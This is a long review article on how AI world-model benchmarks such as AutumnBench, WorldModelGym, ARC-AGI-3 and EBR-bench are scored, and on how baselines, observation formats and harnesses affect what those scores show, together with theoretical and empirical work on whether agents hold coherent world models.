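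Insufficient exploration explains only part of the models' low scores. Warrier and colleagues measured the share of a world's rules that took effect at least once while an agent explored. It was 92.5% for people and between 69% and 83% for the models, which still failed most of the tasks. Models that triggered more of the rules tended to score higher, but the correlations were modest, at 0.29 to 0.40. According to the researchers, models often kept relying on a rule they had inferred earlier even after noticing that new observations contradicted it.

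*Look Before You Leap* (2026) also found weak exploration, this time in language-model agents that had no task. The researchers gave the agents up to 100 steps in each of three environments and counted the important places, objects and states they discovered. They then compared the agents' success at tasks with and without this exploration. Agents that explored badly could do worse at the tasks than if they had not explored.

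### Random play and a perfect simulator

An agent can solve some of Warrier and colleagues' planning challenges without a world model. Their random agent, which picks actions with no memory or learning, reached the goal within 1,000 steps 39.9% of the time on average. It always succeeded in nine worlds, so success there is no evidence of knowledge, and it never reached the goal in 13 others. These results contradict the paper's plain-language summary, which states that only an agent with a correct world model can solve a challenge.

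All five original models did worse on planning than the random agent, but the comparison is uneven. Claude 4 Sonnet's complete record of a problem averaged about 13,000 tokens, enough for perhaps a few dozen grids, so it must have had far fewer steps than the random agent's 1,000. A fair comparison would give both the same number of steps. The researchers publish the random agent's result for each world, so a tester can at least exclude the nine easiest.

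An agent could also earn points for change detection by acting at random. The rule changes only when the agent triggers the change, and random actions did so within 1,000 steps 80% of the time. An agent that acted at random for 1,000 steps and then named the last step as the time of the change would earn at least 0.2 each time the rule had changed, or about 0.16 on average. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B all scored less than that.

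Another baseline agent could run the true program of each world, so it knew every rule, yet it scored well below people on all three types of task. It used this knowledge in simple ways. For planning, it tried sequences of actions in order of length, to a search depth of ten. For change detection, it acted at random and compared the old and new worlds, which can differ by chance alone when a world is unpredictable.

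Warrier and colleagues say that, on the two tasks other than planning, this agent's results are an upper bound for any approach based on predicting the next state. That seems too strong, since an agent with the same simulator could choose its actions better or make more use of the visible parts of a recording. They also conclude from this agent's low scores that the tasks require inference under uncertainty and long-range planning. AutumnBench therefore measures these skills together with knowledge of the rules, and a low score does not show which was missing.

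### One run and one prompt

Each problem was run only once, so luck could affect the scores. If scores vary from problem to problem as much as o3's did in a smaller test, the standard error of an average over 129 problems is between three and four percentage points. The two-point gap between o3 and Claude 4 Sonnet is therefore weak evidence that either model is better.

The wording of the instructions also matters. The researchers tried four prompts on 24 problems from eight worlds. Claude 4 Sonnet's average ranged from 0.06 to 0.26, o3's from 0.15 to 0.22 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.17 to 0.19, and each model did best with a different prompt. Some of this variation may be due to chance because there were so few problems.

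Warrier and colleagues reply that most of the differences are below 0.1 and that people stayed far ahead with every prompt, but they recommend that future tests use several prompts and report the variation. They also found that the six models' ranking on AutumnBench was close to their ranking on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software (rank correlation 0.89), but not to their ranking on a mathematics competition (0.26). This fits their view that the benchmark measures learning from interaction, but six models are too few to rule out other explanations, and the change-detection scores were only weakly related to any of the other benchmarks.

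### Agents that cannot read the instructions

WorldTest begins by explaining the type of challenge, which AutumnBench does with a tutorial for people and a text for language models. A DQN agent like those trained on Atari cannot read that text. It also learns from reward, which is absent during exploration, and it gets no further training to learn what the test requires. AutumnBench does not restrict the form of an agent's knowledge, but in practice it suits agents that understand language.

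The paper sets out how a learned simulator could take the test without reading anything. In masked-frame prediction, a program would simulate many possible continuations, discard those that conflict with the visible cells, and choose the option that appears most often among the rest. In change detection, it would report a change when an observation was much more surprising than the model's own uncertainty could explain:

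−log p(x) > κ × H,

where p(x) is the probability the model gave to the observation, H is the average surprise the model expected at that step, and κ is a threshold that the tester sets using other data. For planning, the program would search through the futures that the model predicts.

This lets reinforcement-learning researchers enter the benchmark, but the score then depends on both the model and these three procedures. The agent with the true simulator shows that a poor procedure can waste perfect knowledge. Testers comparing learned simulators should use the same procedures for all of them.

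### How new the worlds are

AutumnBench's designers want agents to learn the rules by exploring, so the worlds should be new to the agents. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) set out three criteria for such tests in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*. The games should have a new underlying structure, so that a player cannot rely on online guides or knowledge of famous games. They should be intuitive enough for ordinary people to learn. They should also vary in what a player has to understand and how the player can learn it, for example through exploration, instructions or watching others.

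Held-out levels do not meet the first criterion, because the rules stay the same. Ying and colleagues want tests that make resources like NetHack's wiki and guides useless.

Warrier and colleagues say that AutumnBench meets all three criteria, and Ying and colleagues use it as an example. Zenna Tavares and Joshua Tenenbaum worked on both papers, so the endorsement is not independent. Fourteen of the 43 worlds are modelled on known board or puzzle games, including Nim, so a player who recognises the game has less to discover. The second criterion also favours people, because games they find intuitive tend to suit human ways of thinking. Ying and colleagues accept this because they aim to measure human-like adaptation.

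They also want tests to measure how quickly an agent learns, for example by counting the games it needs to reach an average person's level. AutumnBench's score does not include the number of exploration steps, so an agent that explores for 50 steps can get the same score as one that explores for 5,000.

Games soon stop being new once people and models have played them, so Ying and colleagues recommend continually generating new ones. AutumnBench instead has a fixed set and keeps some problems private.

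### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 is the newest model in Warrier and colleagues' paper, and results on a similar test, ARC-AGI-3, suggest that its 39.9% is a poor guide to models of late 2026. ARC-AGI-3 players have to work out the rules and goal of unfamiliar grid games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. After studying 160 replays, ARC Prize named one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model understands an action's immediate effect but not how the game works.

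Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports about 20% for Anthropic's Fable-class models and a higher score for Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 solved five environments that no model had solved before, four of them at or above human level. ARC Prize credits its stronger logical reasoning, which helped it explore and plan in unfamiliar environments. Scores on one benchmark can't be converted into scores on the other, but anyone citing AutumnBench as evidence that humans far outperform models should first run a current model on it.

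### WorldModelGym and agents that supply a simulator

*WorldModelGym*, which the AI company Reka released in 2026, tests predictions without also testing exploration or planning. Its tasks come from Atari games, simulated robots and classic control problems such as those in Gym. The model receives the last eight frames of an episode and five possible sequences of actions, four of them similar and one random. It simulates each sequence and predicts its reward, and a fixed rule then picks the sequence with the highest predicted total.

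Reka has already run all five sequences in the real environment, so it can calculate

normalised regret = (best return − return of the chosen sequence) / (best return − return of the random sequence).

In one task, a robot arm has to press a button. The five sequences earn 620, 272, 265, 211 and 33, and the last is the random one. If the model picks the sequence that earns 272, its regret is (620 − 272) / (620 − 33) = 0.59. Regret is 0 for the best sequence and 1 for the random one.

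A model that chose at random among these five sequences would have an average regret of 0.58, because it would often pick one of the better ones. Reka's description of a regret of 1 as no better than random is therefore easy to misread. Testers should calculate this average for each task before treating a regret of 0.5 as a sign of knowledge. A second measure compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, to catch models that pick the right sequence by luck.

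WorldModelGym uses a modified Gym interface in which the submitted model provides two functions. `init` turns the recent observations into a state, and `step` takes a state and an action and returns the next state with a predicted reward. Gymnasium's `step` takes only an action, because the environment stores its own state. Passing the state back and forth lets the tester try all five sequences from the same starting point. The state can be a list of numbers, a set of tokens or an image, because the scoring program doesn't read it.

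The test therefore restricts the model's internals no more than AutumnBench does, but it requires the model to be a simulator that predicts reward. This excludes a person, or an agent that has learned only which action to take. The agent with the true simulator, which fell short of people on AutumnBench, would have a regret of 0 here wherever chance plays no part. A high regret probably comes from errors in the model's predictions, whereas a poor score on AutumnBench could also come from the search.

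The score still depends on reward. If a model predicted the button and the gripper correctly but everything else on the table wrongly, its score would not drop as long as the rest did not affect the reward. WorldModelGym therefore tests whether predictions are good enough for choosing between plans in one task, which is narrower than what Warrier and colleagues' environment-level queries test.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, Reka had a trained agent play the real game while seeing only the frames that the model predicted. The score was the share of its usual return that the agent kept, so an agent that earned 400 with real frames and 300 with predicted ones gave the model 0.75. Reka fixed the agent beforehand because an agent trained inside a model can learn to avoid situations that the model gets wrong, which hides the errors. The model had to produce frames but not rewards. Higher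 scores were better in that version but lower scores are better in the current one, so a report has to state which version it used.

The current test is also open-loop, meaning the model commits to a whole sequence of actions and gets no new observations along the way. Reka acknowledges that the result therefore does not show how useful the model would be to an agent that has to react over a long episode.

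## Choosing what the agent sees: pixels, text or structured state

A benchmark that doesn't restrict an agent's internals can still favour some agents through its observation format. In *Exploring CausalWorld*, Wang trained agents on the benchmark built by Ahmed and colleagues. Agents given a list of numbers learned to push a block, but none learned to do so when given camera images. An agent that fails a test may lack knowledge of the world, or it may only have trouble reading the observations.

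### One scene in three formats

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal on the other side. A text grid could show the scene with `#` for a wall, `.` for floor, `^` for the agent, `K` for the key, `D` for the door and `G` for the goal.

```
#######
#^.#..#
#K.D.G#
#######
```

A list of objects could describe the same scene as follows, counting columns and rows from 0.

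```
agent: column 1, row 1, facing up
key:   column 1, row 2, gold
door:  column 3, row 2, gold, locked
goal:  column 5, row 2
carrying: nothing
```

If each cell is 12 pixels wide and high, an image of the scene has 84 × 48 = 4,032 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the agent receives 12,096 unlabelled numbers.

| Format | What it gives away | What the agent still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
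| Pixels | Shapes, colours and the full layout | Which pixels form one object, and what each object is |
| Text grid | The division into cells, and the name of everything in the legend | Which cells lie above one another, because a language model reads the rows as one long line |
| List of objects | Names, positions and colours, and that the door is locked | Where the walls are |

The names reveal the most. A language model that reads "key" and "locked door" can plan to use the key before its first move, whereas an agent that sees a yellow patch has to touch it to learn what it does. A test of whether an agent can discover that keys open locked doors should use neutral names such as "object A". The list also includes only what its designer thought mattered. It leaves out the walls, so the agent has to find the one at column 3, row 1 by bumping into it.

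### Agents that learn from scratch

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, built the Pharos software library to separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of reading its observations. They trained DQN on each environment twice, once with images and once with a vector, a list of numbers that fully describes the state. Two of the four kinds of environment were grid worlds with fewer than 100 states, and the other two were versions of *Freeway* and *Breakout* with millions. They varied settings such as the size of the grid or the number of cars, and averaged five runs for each version. They measured regret, the reward lost over the whole of training.

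Neither images nor vectors were easier for the agents in every environment. In the simplest grid world, agents had more regret with images. In *Freeway* and *Breakout* they had more regret with vectors, and in Frozen Lake, a grid world with penalty squares, they did badly with both. The researchers suggest that a vector covering many cars or bricks is a long table of values, which neural networks handle poorly, but they could not test this. The agents also used a different kind of network for each format, so the effect of the format can't be separated from that of the network.

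Conserva and colleagues then tried to predict regret from standard measures of difficulty, such as the number of steps between the two states that are farthest apart. A single formula for all the environments explained only 9% of the variation in regret. Separate formulas for each format explained about 60% for vectors and 30% for images. They conclude that an environment's difficulty depends mostly on how it presents its state.

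The single formula included the observation format only as a fixed amount to add or subtract, so it couldn't describe an effect that changes direction between environments. In Frozen Lake, the standard measures predicted regret very well and the format made no significant difference, while in *Freeway* the format was the only significant predictor. A tester can therefore expect format to matter, but can't infer from one environment which format will be easier in another. The pattern is probably not specific to DQN, since PPO agents' results had a correlation of 0.81 with DQN's.

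de Oliveira, da Luz and colleagues (2024), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, kept the format fixed and changed only the pictures. Their agents solve a sliding puzzle with eight tiles on a 3 by 3 grid. At the start of each episode, the software picks a picture from a pool, cuts it into nine patches and lays them over the grid. The moves are the same for every picture, and so is the reward, which depends on how far the tiles are from their places. With a larger pool, the agent has to recognise more pictures, but the puzzle itself is no harder.

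The researchers measured how many steps an agent needed to reach an 80% success rate, up to a limit of 10 million. All the agents needed more steps as the pool of pictures grew. With two or more pictures, DreamerV3, which learns to predict its environment, needed fewer steps than PPO, but it also failed to solve the puzzle when the pool was large enough. An agent that fails with a larger pool has had trouble with the pictures, because the puzzle takes the same moves with a smaller pool. PPO agents learned faster if they started with an image-processing network from an earlier run, even one trained on different pictures. The averages come from only five runs, and results varied with the pictures drawn, so the researchers would have preferred more runs.

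### Language models given text and images

BALROG tested language models on its six games twice, first with a text description of each scene and then with the same text plus an image. Several models made less progress when they also received the image, although a model that ignored it would have done as well as before. These models date from late 2024, and newer ones may handle images much better. The comparison does not show how well the models would have played from images alone.

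*Gym-V* (2026) provides visual environments with a Gym-compatible interface, and testers can use small add-on programs called wrappers to change what the agent sees. In its experiments, the help included in an agent's observations affected training more than the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm did.

### What a harness adds

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so its harness must send everything the model needs each turn. If the harness sends only the current screen, the model cannot detect that a block has moved. A harness can add memory by including earlier screens, the model's notes or its earlier reasoning. It can also provide tools, such as programs that compare two screens or search for the shortest route.

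Some harnesses parse the raw observation into a list of objects before passing it to the model. Two models can therefore be tested on the same benchmark with different input formats, even though the benchmark offers only one.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its scoring

ARC-AGI-3 is a good example of how much a harness can change a score. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based environments, of which 25 are public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, with no explanation of the rules or the goal. Depending on the environment, the player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

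The designers avoided letters, numbers and recognisable pictures such as keys or flowers, so they would not have allowed the names in the scene above. They also required that random play solve a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, except in the opening levels, which could be easier. On AutumnBench, random play reached the goal in about 40% of planning attempts.

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with a human baseline. For one level it is

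level score = (h / a)²,

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 scores 0.25 and one that takes 100 scores 0.01. The paper's text caps a level's score at 1.15, but its formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow about 1.32, so anyone recalculating scores should check the software.

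Each level's weight is its number, so later levels count for more. Suppose an agent completes the first three of five levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on the second and third. Its score for the environment is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 2.25 / 15 = 0.15. The software stops an agent after five times the median number of human actions on a level. This lowers the agent's score very little, because solving the level at that point would earn a level score of only about 0.04.

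ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public, who each had one attempt at any environment they played. The baseline was originally the second-best player's result on each level, but ARC Prize changed it to the median because one lucky early choice could decide the best scores.

ARC Prize says people can solve 100% of the environments, meaning at least two people solved each one. On the 25 public environments, people succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The baseline for each level includes only people who completed it. An agent that scores 100% has therefore matched a fairly successful player on every level, which most participants did not do.

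### ARC-AGI-3 scores with and without a harness

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the official leaderboard allowed no harness designed for the games, because the organisers wanted to measure the model and not the skill of the harness's builder. Every model received the same short instructions and no tools, though its own replies carried over to later turns. The highest score was 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. To show how easily software can inflate a score, the organisers released a program that gets 100% on the public environments by replaying human moves.

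The foundation also tested harnesses that researchers had built using three of the public environments. On a variant of one environment, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one built at Duke. On another, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that the models could perceive the grid well enough and that success with such a harness does not carry over to unseen environments. The grid did not prevent the model from scoring 97.1% with the harness, but a harness can help a model read a grid, so perception may still have contributed to the scores of 0.0%.

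OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that the official set-up had held back GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI turned on two settings available to all its customers. One keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other, called compaction, condenses a long conversation so that it still fits in the model's context window. With both settings on, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level under the official set-up.

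The Decoder reports an overall score of 38.3% for Sol with these settings, ahead of Claude Opus 5's 30.2%. The two figures probably come from different sets of environments. Sol's official scores were 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the harder semi-private set. OpenAI's claim that Sol's score "tripled" fits the public set, while The Decoder's description of Opus 5 as quadrupling the record fits the semi-private set. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings not developed for ARC-AGI-3, provided that companies report the settings and the cost.

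ARC Prize then began publishing results for two set-ups. With its Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. With a Provider Adapter, the provider's own software preserves the model's reasoning between turns and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) gives September 2026 scores for both set-ups on the semi-private set, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the December results.

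| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, medium reasoning effort (September) | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning effort (September) | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | – |

Both columns use the same games, so much of Astra's loss with the Standard harness came from limits on what it could carry between turns. More reasoning effort raised its score by 24 points with that harness and by almost nothing with the adapter. The adapter also cut the cost of the test at maximum effort from about $26,000 to $17,000, because the model needed fewer calls. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

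Which set-up is better depends on the question. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and Fable 5.2 leads on it. Each company's adapter works differently and ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it preserves, so the second column compares whole products. But that column is closer to the conditions in which people played, since a person remembers what they were thinking a move ago. The 62.7% would be poor evidence that Astra could not work out the rules.

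A harness written for a particular benchmark can raise scores for reasons other than the model's own ability. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Schema, which has a model turn the grid into objects, write the game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far and plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% on the public set with Schema, compared with 13.33% in the official set-up. Part of the gain comes from reruns, since the researchers replayed every game that scored below 80, using a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better result. They could also study the public environments while designing the harness.

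*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard with an open model, no internet access and nine hours on one graphics processor. The agent tries a few actions at a time and records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files it can reread. Contest entries face hidden games, so this score is stronger evidence of learning during play than a score on games the designers could see, although it reflects both the model and its harness.

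### Running one test in several formats

*Agentick* (Berseth, 2026) is a benchmark for comparing observation formats. It shows each scene of its 37 generated grid-world tasks in five formats: a text grid, an English description, a structured list of objects, an image, and arrays of numbers. The Gymnasium interface, rules and actions are the same for all five. An agent's score is its return, rescaled so that random play scores 0 and a hand-written reference program scores 1.

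A tester can use such a benchmark as follows.

1. Choose two or more formats and write down what each one reveals and leaves out.
2. Fix the harness, including its instructions, memory and tools, and use it with every format.
3. Run every format on the same seeds.
4. Repeat the whole comparison with a second harness, in case the first one happens to suit one format.
5. Report every score and the range between them, along with the format and harness used for each.

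Agentick's standard test has 3,700 episodes, so testing each model in five formats with two harnesses would take 37,000 episodes per model. The tester can use a smaller set of tasks for the comparison, as long as they choose it before seeing any results.

In Berseth's results, a small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.023 with the text grid when it had to answer with an action immediately and 0.228 when the harness asked for a few sentences of reasoning first. With the English description and reasoning, it scored 0.181. GPT-5 mini scored 0.309 with the text grid and reasoning. Asking for reasoning therefore raised Qwen's text-grid score by 0.205, more than the 0.081 difference between the two models when both used the text grid and reasoning.

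Reasoning no longer helped after Berseth trained Qwen on 250,000 examples of the reference programs' moves. The trained model scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it. A harness that improves one model's score may therefore not improve another's.

Berseth suggests that text grids beat English because a compact layout suits spatial reasoning. The English format may also leave out information. In one example, the goal is 8 cells to the right and 3 cells down, but the English description is "a goal to your right (11 steps)". A model that went 11 cells to the right would miss it. Berseth acknowledges that the formats are not equivalent and notes that some objects can hide others in the image. Listing what each format leaves out, as in the first step, would help a tester avoid mistaking missing information for poor reasoning.

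The range also matters in Agentick's headline table, which gives each Qwen model's best result from four combinations of format and harness, while GPT-5 mini ran with only one. It would be fairer to choose the combination on the 2,000 training seeds that Agentick provides for each task and difficulty, then run only that one on the test seeds. The PPO agents received small greyscale images, so they had to tell a gold key from a red one by its shade of grey. Comparing them with the language models therefore compares formats as well as ways of learning.

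A harness can prevent a task from measuring the ability it was designed to test. Agentick has four memory tasks, but both of its built-in harnesses send the model only the current observation, so GPT-5 mini's score of 0.348 on those tasks can't come from remembering earlier observations. To test memory, a tester would have to write a harness that keeps a history.

If a report compares people with models, both should get an equivalent view. In ARC Prize's study, people and models received the same short instructions and list of available actions, but people looked at a coloured screen while the models received a grid of colour numbers. AutumnBench also showed people and models its worlds through different interfaces. If a model accepts images, the tester can also run it with the screen that people saw. If its score hardly changes, the observation format is unlikely to explain a gap between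 the model and people.

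## Deciding whether a score shows world knowledge

An agent could keep a high score under a different harness and observation format and still not know how its world works. One group of researchers has proved that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. Another group has trained systems that do one task almost perfectly despite having a badly muddled model of the world behind it.

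### A proof that general agents have a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that receive a goal and act to reach it. A goal may have several steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher. It may also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The number of steps is the goal's depth. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent, where δ is the agent's failure rate.

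The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its rules never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same situation.

Under these conditions, an observer can work out the environment's transition function just from the agent's choices. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and let P̂ be the observer's estimate. Then

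|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition that happens half the time and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent can handle goals of depth 101, and at most 0.0075 if it can handle goals of depth 10,001.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose pushing a block on a slippery floor moves it 70% of the time, and the observer wants to find this figure. The agent is given a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button, then push the block ten times from the same spot and have it move at most r times. Or it can press the right button, then make the same ten pushes and have the block move more than r times. The first button press shows which bet the agent takes. The observer repeats this for different values of r.

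| r | Chance of at most r moves | Chance of more than r moves | Best first button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

If a perfect agent switches buttons at r = 7, the true probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. More pushes narrow the range. An imperfect agent may pick the wrong button when the two chances are close, so its switching point is less exact. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole transition function.

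Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

The theorem does not cover agents that pursue only goals one step ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices put no useful limits on the transition probabilities, because it can choose the best action without knowing how likely that action is to work. PHYRE is close to this case, which is consistent with an image classifier doing well on it.

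Even for general agents, the result shows only that the policy contains enough information to rebuild the transition function. The agent may not use a model to plan. It may also know little about rare events, because the error in a rebuilt probability can be larger than the probability itself.

The assumption that the agent sees everything rules out most games. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops this assumption and also allows agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. Its goals have no time limit, so after the first button press an agent can wander at random until it happens to have made all the pushes, and it may reach the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false, and that an agent whose goals concern only what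 it can observe need not know the hidden world.

The range of goals is the hardest condition for a benchmark to meet. An agent trained on an Atari game has only one goal, a high score, so the theorem does not apply to it however well it plays.

### Good predictions from an incoherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that plays a version of Connect Four by picking one of the seven columns at random, without using any information about the board. In this version, the players keep dropping disks until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, the program's move is legal in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A test that counted legal moves would give the program a nearly perfect score.

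The researchers therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test takes two sequences of moves that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states and checks whether the model finds the continuations that are possible from only one of the states.

They trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction in Manhattan taxi routes, then applied these tests to the models. The street network has 4,580 intersections. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random ones. The researchers also simulated detours by replacing some of the models' turns with random legal ones, and checked whether the models still completed a valid route.

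| Test | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random routes |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely next turn is legal | about 100% | about 100% |
| Compression score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | 69% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | 8% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced | 0% | 74% |

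The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new trips when there were no detours. When one turn in ten was replaced, it almost always failed, although the streets were the same.

The researchers drew a street map from the directions given by the model trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors might produce a strange map even if the model knew the streets well, so the researchers also drew a map from directions based on the true map, with errors added at the same rate. That map was much closer to reality.

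*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's knowledge carries over to a new task. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted the planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then gave it some more training to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

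Under Newton's law, the force between two masses is proportional to their product divided by the square of the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One depended on only one of the masses and not on distance. The search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

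Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how this can happen. Models trained on game records preferred a legal move about 90% of the time. When the researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a model that only has to predict moves gains little from telling them apart.

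These tests can also underestimate a model. In the taxi experiments, the researchers could read the current intersection from the network's internal activity more than 90% of the time, so the network held some knowledge of location. A network may hold information that a small amount of extra training doesn't teach it to use. The force experiment is therefore stronger evidence about what the model could do with its knowledge than about all it had stored.

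### Why both results can be true

The taxi model trained on shortest routes does not meet the theorem's conditions. To be covered, it would have to finish trips after detours in the same city almost as often as the best possible navigator, and it usually failed to finish them. The experiments agree with the theorem in that the model that coped with more detours also had higher compression and distinction scores.

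Researchers also use "world model" to mean different things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers everything from predictive models and learned simulators to video generators. Richens and colleagues mean transition probabilities that an observer can recover from an agent's choices. Vafa and colleagues look for a consistent set of states that a model uses across tasks. Anyone who claims that an agent "has a world model" should specify which meaning they intend.

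Adapting to changed rules takes more knowledge than reaching new goals. Richens and colleagues give the example of two features of a world that always change together. As long as the rules stay the same, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which feature causes the other. If someone changes one feature directly, as a tester can in CausalWorld, the agent needs to know which is the cause. A tester who wants evidence of causal knowledge therefore has to change the rules as well as the goals.

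### Separating what an agent brought from what it learned

Even good evidence that an agent has knowledge does not show where the knowledge came from. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test that uses an obscure card-based board game, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. A game has 21 objectives, and a person needs two to four hours to play through the section used in the test. The model plays this section ten times and can keep notes, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs.

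To measure learning, Epoch AI also runs the model with just two playthroughs, both of which count. The difference between the two scores is the learning score. Suppose model A completes 14 objectives after ten playthroughs and 13 with only two, while model B completes nine and four. Model A is the better player, but model B learned more from practice. The two-playthrough score doesn't measure only earlier knowledge, since a model can learn something from reading the rulebook and playing twice.

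In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* reported that scores stayed flat across up to 30 playthroughs. Newer models did better than older ones, but they had started higher. They tried few of the available card decks, although they could use most of their playthroughs to experiment.

That finding is now out of date. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models gained two or three. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou names Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people is approximate because Epoch AI subtracts a person's score on the first two playthroughs from their score on the last two, and people knew that the early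 ones did not count.

High scores can also come from a narrow discovery. GPT-6 Astra's results jumped after it found a card that lets a player avoid much of the game's strategy. The best human player had used the same card. Epoch AI has since banned the card because the aim was to measure learning across the whole game.

Minecraft presents the opposite problem, because models are trained on a lot of text about it. In *MineExplorer*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to separate general knowledge, such as that a person needs a tool to dig, from facts about the game, such as its crafting recipes. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a summary of Minecraft's rules and had it remove tasks that depended mainly on such facts, which left 1,497 of 3,382 tasks. From these they built 813 scenes with one to four linked steps, and people checked each scene. The instructions leave out some of the steps, so an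 agent may have to realise that it needs a tool before it can mine a block.

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, completing 78% of the one-step tasks but only 24% of the longer ones. Longer tasks are harder partly because every step has to succeed. But if each step had the same 78% chance of success as a one-step task, the model would complete about half of the longer tasks, so working out and coordinating hidden steps probably added to the difficulty.

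The filter makes a model less likely to fail for lack of a Minecraft fact, but a model that has read a guide to the game may still find materials faster. A language model decided what counted as general knowledge, and that same model came first in the results, although human checks and fixed scoring rules reduce the risk of bias.

### How the environment can change the ranking

Researchers often use a score to argue that one learning method is better than another, for example that agents which learn a model of their environment beat agents that don't. Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024), in *Can we hop in general?*, tested how far such a conclusion depends on the environment. They used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward, which is included in two widely used collections, OpenAI Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite.

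The two versions look alike, but in the DeepMind version the robot has an extra joint, the reward per step is always between 0 and 1, and the episode continues after a fall. The researchers trained new agents in each version, so they compared learning methods and did not test whether an agent trained in one version could work in the other. They repeated the training 30 times for each method.

In the Gym version, SAC, which learns without a model of the environment, did well, but MBPO and ALM, which learn a model, matched or beat it. In the DeepMind version, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher who tested on only one version would therefore have preferred SAC or the methods that learn a model depending on which version they used.

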